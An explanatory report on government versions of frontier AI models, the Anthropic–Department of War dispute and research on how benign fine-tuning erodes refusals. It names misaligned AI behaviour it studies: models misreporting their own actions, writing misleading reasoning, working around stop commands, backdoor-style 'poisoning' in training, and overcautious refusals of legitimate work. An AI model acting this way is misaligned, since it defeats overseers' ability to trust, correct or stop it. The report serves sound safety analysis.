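# Keeping alignment properties intact in customised government versions of frontier AI models

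## What is a government version of a frontier model, and which properties are at stake?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini. Developers sell a standard form of these models, the General version, to the public and ordinary businesses. Some developers also supply governments, mostly defence and intelligence agencies, with a Government version, which has different weights (the numbers inside a model that are set by training and determine its behaviour), different filters or a different usage policy. Customisation is any change to the weights, surrounding software or contract that produces a Government version.

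Agencies want such variants because a General version declines some requests that are everyday work for a soldier or an analyst. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, and advertises that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Customisation might also have unintended effects. A model might start to help with requests that nobody meant to unlock, or become less honest with its users. It might also lose some of its oversight hooks, the points at which people outside the model can observe, record, limit or stop what it does. Almost all the published experiments on these questions used open models, many of them small. Companies have published very little about how their Government versions behave.

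In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry wants a model to help its analysts read intelligence reports on arms smuggling. An analyst asks the General version how a certain network moved missile parts across a border. It declines because a stranger asking the same question could be seeking smuggling advice. The ministry therefore asks for a version tuned on several thousand old reports, each paired with an analyst's question and a good answer.

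### Where refusal, honesty and oversight come from

Training starts with pre-training, in which a developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse any requests. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the data beforehand, which is the earliest safeguard. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for this approach on the ground that later safeguards are not yet robust. Filtering can also remove dual-use knowledge, which serves both protection and harm. A developer could train this knowledge back in fairly efficiently, but an adversary would find it expensive, so a government that wanted it restored would mainly need the developer's help.

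The next step is alignment training, the part of later training that shapes how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answers they rated well. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and train it to withstand them. The model's refusals, honesty and readiness to accept correction come largely from this stage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a known weakness on honesty, because a model trained too hard for human approval can become flattering or deceptive.

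Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, together with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Anthropic's document covers only its mainline, general-access models. Askell and colleagues add that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution", without naming them, so readers cannot assume that the public text describes what any particular government version should do.

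Alignment training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so further training for any purpose can disturb the model's alignment. A model trained to decline a question generally still contains the answer. Researchers have developed separate "unlearning" methods to suppress the knowledge itself, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates the current ones as fragile.

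Because alignment training sometimes fails, developers add runtime filters, which are separate software that checks prompts or answers and can block them. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A pre-model guard classifies the prompt before the model processes it, which saves computation when the prompt is plainly malicious. A post-model guard classifies the prompt and answer together, and with this extra context the same classifier can catch harm that it missed when given only the prompt.

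The outermost layer is the usage policy, a set of rules that the customer accepts by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided a lawsuit by Anthropic against the US Department of War (the Department of Defense), lists three layers of protection on commercial Claude: alignment training, safeguards that detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity in real time, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of that protection. The judge found that the usage policy was purely contractual for the Department's work and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

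The layers back one another up. If a member of the public asks for help with a nerve agent, a filter may stop the prompt, the model may decline it, a second filter may stop the answer, and the company may close the account. Without the filters, only the model's trained refusal can block the request, so a weakness that was tolerable in the General version can become serious in a Government version with identical weights.

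### Six ways to customise a model

Customisation runs from a change of wording in a contract to a rebuilt model. The table goes from lightest to deepest.

| Customisation | Layer it touches | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Usage policy | Same holder as before: developer, cloud host or client |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, on top of alignment training | Same holder as before |
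| Filter settings | Runtime filters | Same holder as before |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Alignment training | The developer, which may deliver a copy to the client |
| Fine-tuning by the client | Alignment training | The developer, if the client trains through an online service; otherwise the client |
| Open-weight model altered by a contractor | Potentially every layer | The contractor and usually the client |

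Contract terms are the lightest form of customisation because they don't change the software. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions to the company's general usage policy for carefully selected agencies. Such an exception permits a use but doesn't make the model perform it. If the ministry in the example signed one, its analysts would still get refusals when they asked about missile parts.

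A system prompt is standing text that the model receives before every conversation. The developer xAI lists system prompts as a safeguard, separate from safety training and input and output filters, in a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A client can also write a system prompt, and the ministry might use one to state that all users are cleared analysts studying smuggling. How much that statement changes the model's behaviour depends on what alignment training taught the model to accept. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that runs from the company's own rules through developers' instructions to users' requests. Askell and colleagues write that, under Anthropic's rules, a business customer may give Claude a new name or confine it to certain tasks, but may not have it claim to be human to someone who sincerely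 asks, or give users false information that could deceive them.

The next option is to change the filter settings. If a filter blocks the smuggling reports before they reach the model, the filter's operator can loosen it for this client and tighten it again later without changing the model's weights.

Fine-tuning is the first step on the list that alters the model itself. It means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the developer does this, the people who did the original alignment training can repeat their safety tests on the result. A client can also fine-tune the model itself and pick the examples, which a ministry with secret reports has an obvious reason to prefer. The client doesn't need to hold the weights, because some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

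The deepest form of customisation begins with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. A contractor can retrain it, leave out the filters and run it where the original developer cannot monitor it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that safeguards on such models are easier to remove, that their use is harder to monitor, and that nobody can recall the weights after release. The licence may restrict use, but the developer has few practical ways to check compliance.

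How deeply a model is customised and who holds its weights vary independently, so the table is not a scale of how much control the developer loses. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deployment restricted to the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software running and its own cleared staff involved. Under such terms, a model could be heavily fine-tuned and still be accessible to the developer. Anthropic, by contrast, only supplied its model to the Department or a main contractor, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed copy. That would be true even of a copy with no customisation.

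### Defining the three properties so that a tester can measure them

**Refusal** means that the model declines the right requests. To measure it, a tester needs one list of requests that the model should decline from this client and another of requests that it should answer. Harmful compliance is the share of the first list that the model answers, and over-refusal is the share of the second that it declines.

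Suppose the ministry's tester writes 200 harmful requests and 200 legitimate ones. The General version declines 190 of the harmful requests and 60 of the legitimate ones, so harmful compliance is 5% and over-refusal is 30%. After tuning, the model declines 150 of the harmful requests and 6 of the legitimate ones. Over-refusal has dropped to 3%, as the ministry hoped, but harmful compliance has risen to 25%. The refusal rate over all 400 requests would fall from 62.5% to 39%, and nobody could tell from that alone whether the tuning had gone well.

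The lists depend on the client. The question about missile parts may belong on the harmful list for the public, but it belongs on the legitimate list for the ministry. Similarly, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that a general version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. Over-refusal should be measured because it has real downsides. Askell and colleagues hold that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one.

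**Honesty** is harder to pin down. Askell and colleagues break it into seven parts, among them truthfulness, calibration, transparency and not deceiving or manipulating people. OpenAI's version, in the wording that *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays, is being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. For testing, these reduce to:

- No false statements. The tester looks for cases in which the model gives the right answer to a neutral question and a wrong one when the wrong one would please the user. This separates dishonesty from plain ignorance.
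- Uncertainty admitted. Of the answers that the model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out to be correct.
- No concealment. The model's account of its own actions should match the record of them. If the analyst's model skipped three attachments out of twelve, it should not report that it read them all.

This definition covers what the model asserts in its own voice to the people it works for. Askell and colleagues exclude performative assertions, which both sides understand not to be the speaker's own view, such as a persuasive essay written on request. The exclusion matters a good deal in defence work, because it means that a model that drafts a decoy message for a military deception exercise has not lied to the officer who asked for it. Whether the model should draft the message is a separate question about refusal. A model can also withhold a secret without being dishonest,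 as long as it does not deny what it is withholding.

**Oversight hooks** are partly in the software around the model, and a tester can begin by checking which ones exist. Does the system log prompts and answers? Can a filter block them? Can people read the model's reasoning, the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer? Can someone stop the model in the middle of a task, and how quickly? The tester also has to record who can use each hook, since in a classified deployment the client may see logs that the developer never will.

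Some of this does depend on the weights, so fine-tuning can damage oversight even where every log and filter still works. Readable reasoning is of little use if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, and models can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning when training rewards them for it. A stop button is less useful if the model works around it. Askell and colleagues ask only that Claude not actively undermine the properly authorised people who act as a check on it, for example when they tell it to stop; it need not obey every order. A tester can measure this by giving a model a task, interrupting it and counting how often it carries on.

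### Intended changes, side effects and the client's wishes

An intended change is one that the client and the developer agreed to make. For the ministry, it is the drop in over-refusal on smuggling reports. A side effect is any other change that comes with it. The tuned model will now also write a convincing email to trick a civil servant into giving up a password, a task unrelated to smuggling. It has also become less honest. It copies the confident house style of the old reports even when it lacks the evidence, so only 60% of the answers it calls 90% certain are right.

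Askell and colleagues give a reason to expect effects of this sort. They report Anthropic's understanding, from training its own models, that teaching even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even where that does not serve the person, might generalise from this to caring more about covering itself than about the user. This is a developer's judgment about its General versions, and the example is hypothetical. It does not show how large the effects are or that any Government version has suffered them.

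Testers can draw this distinction only if someone first writes down the intended change. The description needs to be specific, because "fewer refusals" would cover the password email as well as the missile parts. If the description were "answer questions about the content of smuggling reports for cleared analysts", a tester could count the email as a fault.

Not every client will see this as a fault. A cooperating client wants to keep the remaining safeguards, so it will report the password email and wait for a corrected model. The danger in that case is accidental loss of safeguards, which careful training and testing can reduce. A non-cooperating client wants the safeguards gone and will be pleased with the email, so the safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. Custody of the weights then becomes decisive, because a client without them has to persuade the developer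 to remove the safeguards, while a client that has them can try to do it itself.

Actual clients can be harder to classify as cooperating or non-cooperating. In late 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department was therefore a non-cooperating client, in the sense used here, on the usage policy. But the dispute was over contract terms, and demanding their removal is different from demanding a model that deceives its users or cannot be stopped. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department and states that it is not supplying models with "guardrails off" or without safety training.

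A military client has strong reasons to want honest answers and a working stop button, whatever it thinks of a company's usage policy. The ministry in the example might want every refusal removed and still be alarmed if its model overstated its confidence. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a client cooperates on each property than to classify whole governments as cooperative or uncooperative.

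## What have governments asked AI companies to change?

The best-documented requests come from the United States. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models, for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence decisions and "warfighting". The government has since pressed for changes to how often models refuse, to their safety settings and, most insistently, to its contracts with the companies. The public knows far more about the contracts than about the models, because judges and reporters have quoted the clauses at length, while changes to the weights appear mainly in the companies' own short announcements.

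### Claude Gov and the CDC's refusals

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. The Pentagon used Claude to turn large amounts of unsorted information into readable intelligence. This work had no connection to weapons. The Department of War began using Claude Gov in March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

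Claude Gov appears to differ from the general version at every layer. Anthropic says it refuses less often when handling classified material, understands intelligence and defence documents better, and is stronger in certain languages and with cybersecurity data. Such improvements normally require further training, so the weights very probably changed, though Anthropic did not describe the training in its announcement.

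Taken at face value, the advertised change in refusals is narrow. A model that stops refusing material because it is marked secret is not necessarily more willing to explain how to make a nerve agent. Anthropic also states that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. Repeating tests after customisation gives a developer a chance to notice side effects. But the announcement contains no scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude Gov did as well as the General version, or how Anthropic scored the refusals it had removed on purpose.

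The filters are weaker than on the commercial model, since Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy is looser too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, by January 2026, the version for the Department's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first, the Department did not treat those two bans as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced that Claude Gov would be available to all three branches.

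The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had no Government version of Claude in 2025, so the refusals it met came from the commercial one. The published account doesn't include the prompts, but a public health agency has obvious reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a developer has obvious reasons to make a General version cautious about such questions. It is also unclear whether Anthropic solved the problem by changing the model, a filter or the terms of use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or disliked the solution. Even so, the government's lawyers later cited the episode as one reason the Department had lost trust in Anthropic.

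### From "any lawful use" to "minimal refusal rates"

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Department contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading that contrasted "Hard-Nosed Realism" with "Utopian Idealism". It changes only contract terms, so a client that also wants the model to refuse less often has to ask for that separately.

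The Department asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". The request is in a clause of a heavily redacted contract document, labelled "P00003", which Biddle obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document expands the company's 2025 prototype deal, which was worth up to $200 million over two years.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause became binding. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the Department had proposed the language in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. Several facts suggest otherwise. The lawsuit had asked only for final, executed contracts, and the government had marked none of the released documents as drafts. A separate paper that both parties signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded "P00003". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed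 to Biddle that the document was the executed version. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the Department needed more time to look into it. OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the Department, so the request is well established, but whether OpenAI accepted it will remain uncertain until the final text is released.

The ministry's 400 test requests illustrated that an overall refusal rate is a poor specification even for a client with modest aims. This clause could have come from an official who only wanted analysts to stop getting pointless refusals, or from one who wanted a model that refuses nothing. The redacted passages may narrow it. As it stands, a supplier could satisfy it by changing the weights, the system prompt or the filters, which carry quite different risks of side effects.

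### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI reached a further agreement with the Department on 27 February 2026, for use on classified systems. The company announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the "social credit" kind. The published contract language is more qualified. It allows all lawful purposes, and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department writes its own policy, which raises the question of whether it could later loosen this restriction. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which a cloud-only contract does not allow.

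On 2 March the parties added firmer wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially bought personal data. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

OpenAI has promised no "guardrails off" models and says it remains unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. This rules out wholesale removal but still allows a lower refusal rate, because a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to answer more military questions would still be safety-trained. It is therefore unclear whether the model's weights differ from those of the General version. OpenAI keeps control of the filters.

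The two companies made different concessions. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in the contract but kept technical control over the deployment. Anthropic had already handed over models that it could neither monitor nor switch off, but it kept two contractual bans. Each has criticised the other's choice. OpenAI wrote that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Both criticisms have some force, because a contractual ban that the supplier cannot monitor depends on the client's good faith, and a technical safeguard stops only the uses it is designed to detect.

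Less is documented about Google and xAI. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. If "settings" means filter thresholds, the weights need not change and either side could reverse the adjustment. But a standing duty would let the government loosen safeguards after the contract is signed, without a new negotiation in which the developer could object. The Department also offers ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. Hosting a model there does not by itself alter any safeguard. The platform is relevant here mainly because the Department first told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions during talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on it.

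The companies' published statements of values do little to fill these gaps. Anthropic's constitution covers only general-access models, so it does not establish which requests Claude Gov should refuse. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, models should be faithful to human intent only within boundaries that OpenAI sets. It is hard to say where those boundaries lie for a government version when the client is a military with lawful powers that no ordinary customer has. OpenAI's February promises about safety training are more specific on this point than the general principle.

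### The case for each side in the Anthropic dispute

The Department first argues that authority over military operations belongs to elected officials and their appointees, who answer for those operations under laws that Congress and the courts can enforce, and not to Anthropic, which nobody elected. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over operational decisions. He told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that the Department had other vendors who had never raised such concerns. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a milder version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical product creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

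Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the Department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander could hardly plan around such a call. Michael was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Press accounts in the court record, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises, connect the episode to the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. Claude was for a time the only model of its kind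 on the classified networks, and MeriTalk reports that Michael acknowledged the difficulty of relying on one provider there.

Anthropic's argument was mainly about what the model could do safely. Amodei accepted that the Department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It also feared that Claude, when used for surveillance, might gather more information about Americans than the user had intended. It added that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This was a direct reply to the "any lawful use" formula, since lawfulness is a weak guide to what is acceptable if the law is out of date. Amodei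 repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. After the break, Anthropic offered to keep providing its models and engineering support at nominal cost for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

Anthropic's reliability argument depends on the model. The Department could test whether Claude can select targets reliably, and a better model might pass. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values and its founding purpose, and no test result would remove that objection. The Department has a strong reply to the objection about values, which is that it can buy elsewhere. Its reply to the reliability argument, that it has legal authority to use Claude for the task, is weaker because legal authority is no evidence that Claude can do the task. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns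 "understandable" while praising Claude's capabilities.

He also set a deadline of 27 February for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth formalised it on 3 March, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

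### Two courts on the power to shape a model through training

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. That case concerned section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts and held that openly insisting on contract terms does not qualify. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it due process. Her ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier.

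The government's account of the technical risk changed during the case. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After it emerged that the company had no access to deployed copies, the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" the next version during training so that it reflected the company's own moral and policy judgements. The judge gave three answers. First, a deployed Claude model does not change, and an upgrade means replacing it with a newly trained one. Second, the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate the intended uses, and the Department decides whether to install it. Third, many defence software suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic.

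Her second answer matters most, and it rests on the evidence before her. The government had offered nothing to show that the existing tests would miss a planted behaviour. She did not find that such tests catch everything a developer might train into a model.

On 25 September 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit decided the other case, No. 26-1049, voting two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Among other things, the Act covers a person who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" neutrally. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that on this reading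 the word means only to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" means to decline to grant or allow. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held them irrelevant.

Anthropic's best technical argument, which it had also made in California, was that it has no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Department cannot make do with AI systems "trapped in amber". On this reasoning, the developer cannot alter a frozen copy, but a military that wants to keep up must continue to accept new models, each shaped by the developer's latest choices.

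Both courts thus accepted that a developer exerts influence by training the next model. Judge Lin found, on the evidence before her, that testing and control over installation adequately addressed that influence. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the influence itself as part of a risk that the Secretary was entitled to avoid. If that reasoning stands, it could reach well beyond usage policies to alignment training, which shapes how a model functions and can train it to refuse requests. The decision arose from a dispute about a contract term and did not order any company to train its refusals away. But a developer that wants to keep a safeguard against the Department's wishes now has reason to fear exclusion, even if it explains itself openly and sincerely.

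Judge Karen Henderson made much the same objection in dissent. She read the surrounding verbs, such as "sabotage", as limiting the Act to intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, and thought it could not cover a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association for technology firms, shares her alarm, which is unsurprising given its members' interests.

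The courts also disagreed about motive. In an opinion reproduced at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority found that Anthropic's advocacy had not caused the exclusion. It reasoned that the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, that the Department had responded through 2024 and 2025 by giving it more work, and that the Department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Judge Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same history, partly because Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in the posts that announced the measures. The courts disagreed less about the definition of risk, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

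Neither case is necessarily over. The government appealed Judge Lin's preliminary injunction in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

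## Does fine-tuning on ordinary professional data weaken refusals?

The Pentagon demanded deliberate changes. More commonly, a client trains a model on its own harmless documents and expects its safety to stay the same. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few deliberately harmful examples could undo a model's refusals, and that harmless examples could weaken them too. According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), the harmless data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the finding covered a frontier model of the time.

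Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result, but the size of the effect is very hard to predict. After training on harmless data, some models refuse as reliably as before, while others answer most harmful requests. These experiments used open models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters, and none tested a government version.

### Medical models, the nearest analogue

Medicine is the closest well-studied parallel to defence work. Doctors, like intelligence analysts, have good reasons to ask about things that a General version treats as potentially harmful, such as lethal doses. Many groups have also released medical models built from public general models, so researchers can compare each medical model with its original.

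In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to medical ethics when a user pushes them over several turns. They used AI models to write requests that violate 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association and turn them into Japanese conversations that start innocently and escalate. They ran each of 22 models through 2,345 three-turn conversations and had two other models score every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, a medical fine-tune of it, scored 4.50. In the 32-billion-weight pair, the general model scored 6.40 and the medical fine-tune 4.85.

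The larger model lost more, which suggests that scale may not protect refusals, although two pairs from one model family cannot establish a trend. The test also measures resistance to sustained manipulation, and the original Qwen models were already mediocre at that. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both General versions, stayed above 9 throughout.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead tested models on 1,100 single questions. These cover ten kinds of harm, including covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and many use clinical or forensic language. A GPT-5 model judged whether each answer contained anything unsafe, and agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. UltraMedical, a medical model trained from it, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and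 most of those were specific enough to act on. But a different medical fine-tune of the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%. Medical subject matter alone therefore cannot explain UltraMedical's higher rate, and the details of the training must matter a great deal.

Some of the other bad scores in that study are weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning than they seem. JSL-Med-Sft-Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 62.7% of the time, but its developer had started from a base model that had few refusals to lose and already gave unsafe answers about 53% of the time. Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B was also built from a base model, and its rate of unsafe answers fell from 59.7% to 23.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the safety examples that its developers included among the medical ones.

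Nakao and Takemoto (2026), *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found more mixed results. They put models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Of 14 medical models, seven violated medical ethics less often than their general counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

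The UltraMedical models were among those that did better in the robot study, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with written questions. The different starting points may partly explain this. Every Llama model in the robot study violated medical ethics in more than 60% of trials, so UltraMedical had few refusals to lose, whereas its predecessor had handled almost all the written questions safely.

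### Law, finance and code

Released models are hard to use as evidence because outsiders rarely know everything that went into them. Seth and colleagues did the training themselves, giving four general models one pass over harmless data from up to five fields. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. They then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the change in percentage points.

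| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Legal training weakened refusals more than medical training did in both Llama models. Subject matter is a poor predictor of the effect, since the same code data left Qwen3-4B almost unchanged but cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-3B refused from 78% to 14%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. The team works at Lexsi Labs, which licenses the testing and repair software that the paper introduces, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious.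 But *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that ordinary LoRA training on medical questions weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports much smaller effects in similar fields. Paramkusham fine-tuned three very small models on roughly 9,500 to 15,000 examples from healthcare, law or finance, then gave them 200 plainly worded harmful requests. Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse 1.5% of the requests before fine-tuning, compared with 11.8% after fine-tuning on healthcare data, 4.3% on finance and 2.2% on law. Llama 3.2 1B's rate rose from 8.5% to between 10.2% and 13.3%. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning.

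A general test can also miss the failures that matter most to a particular client. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On requests inviting discriminatory lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by a trait such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. The original model already handled these requests poorly, so the paper's word "collapse" is a little strong. But a ministry that tested its tuned model only on standard lists of harmful requests could overlook similar failures in intelligence work.

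Medical fine-tuning may also increase bias. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) gave models 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details. Qwen3-8B made biased judgements in 6 pairs, and its medically fine-tuned version in 13.

### How harmless training could weaken a refusal

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes how a model begins its answers. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Here is" will probably go on to help. Qi and colleagues (2025), cited in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, reported that alignment training often affects mainly the first few tokens. Training on examples that have nothing to do with harm can therefore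 weaken refusals. In the ministry's training set, every question gets a direct answer. Training on it makes direct openings more likely in general, and some of that tendency may carry over to harmful requests.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They repeated this with two versions that had first received extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and one on 10,000. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to 85.7% in the first and from 0% to 59.6% in the second. When the team then made every answer begin with an apology, these rates fell to 34.9% and 2.1%.

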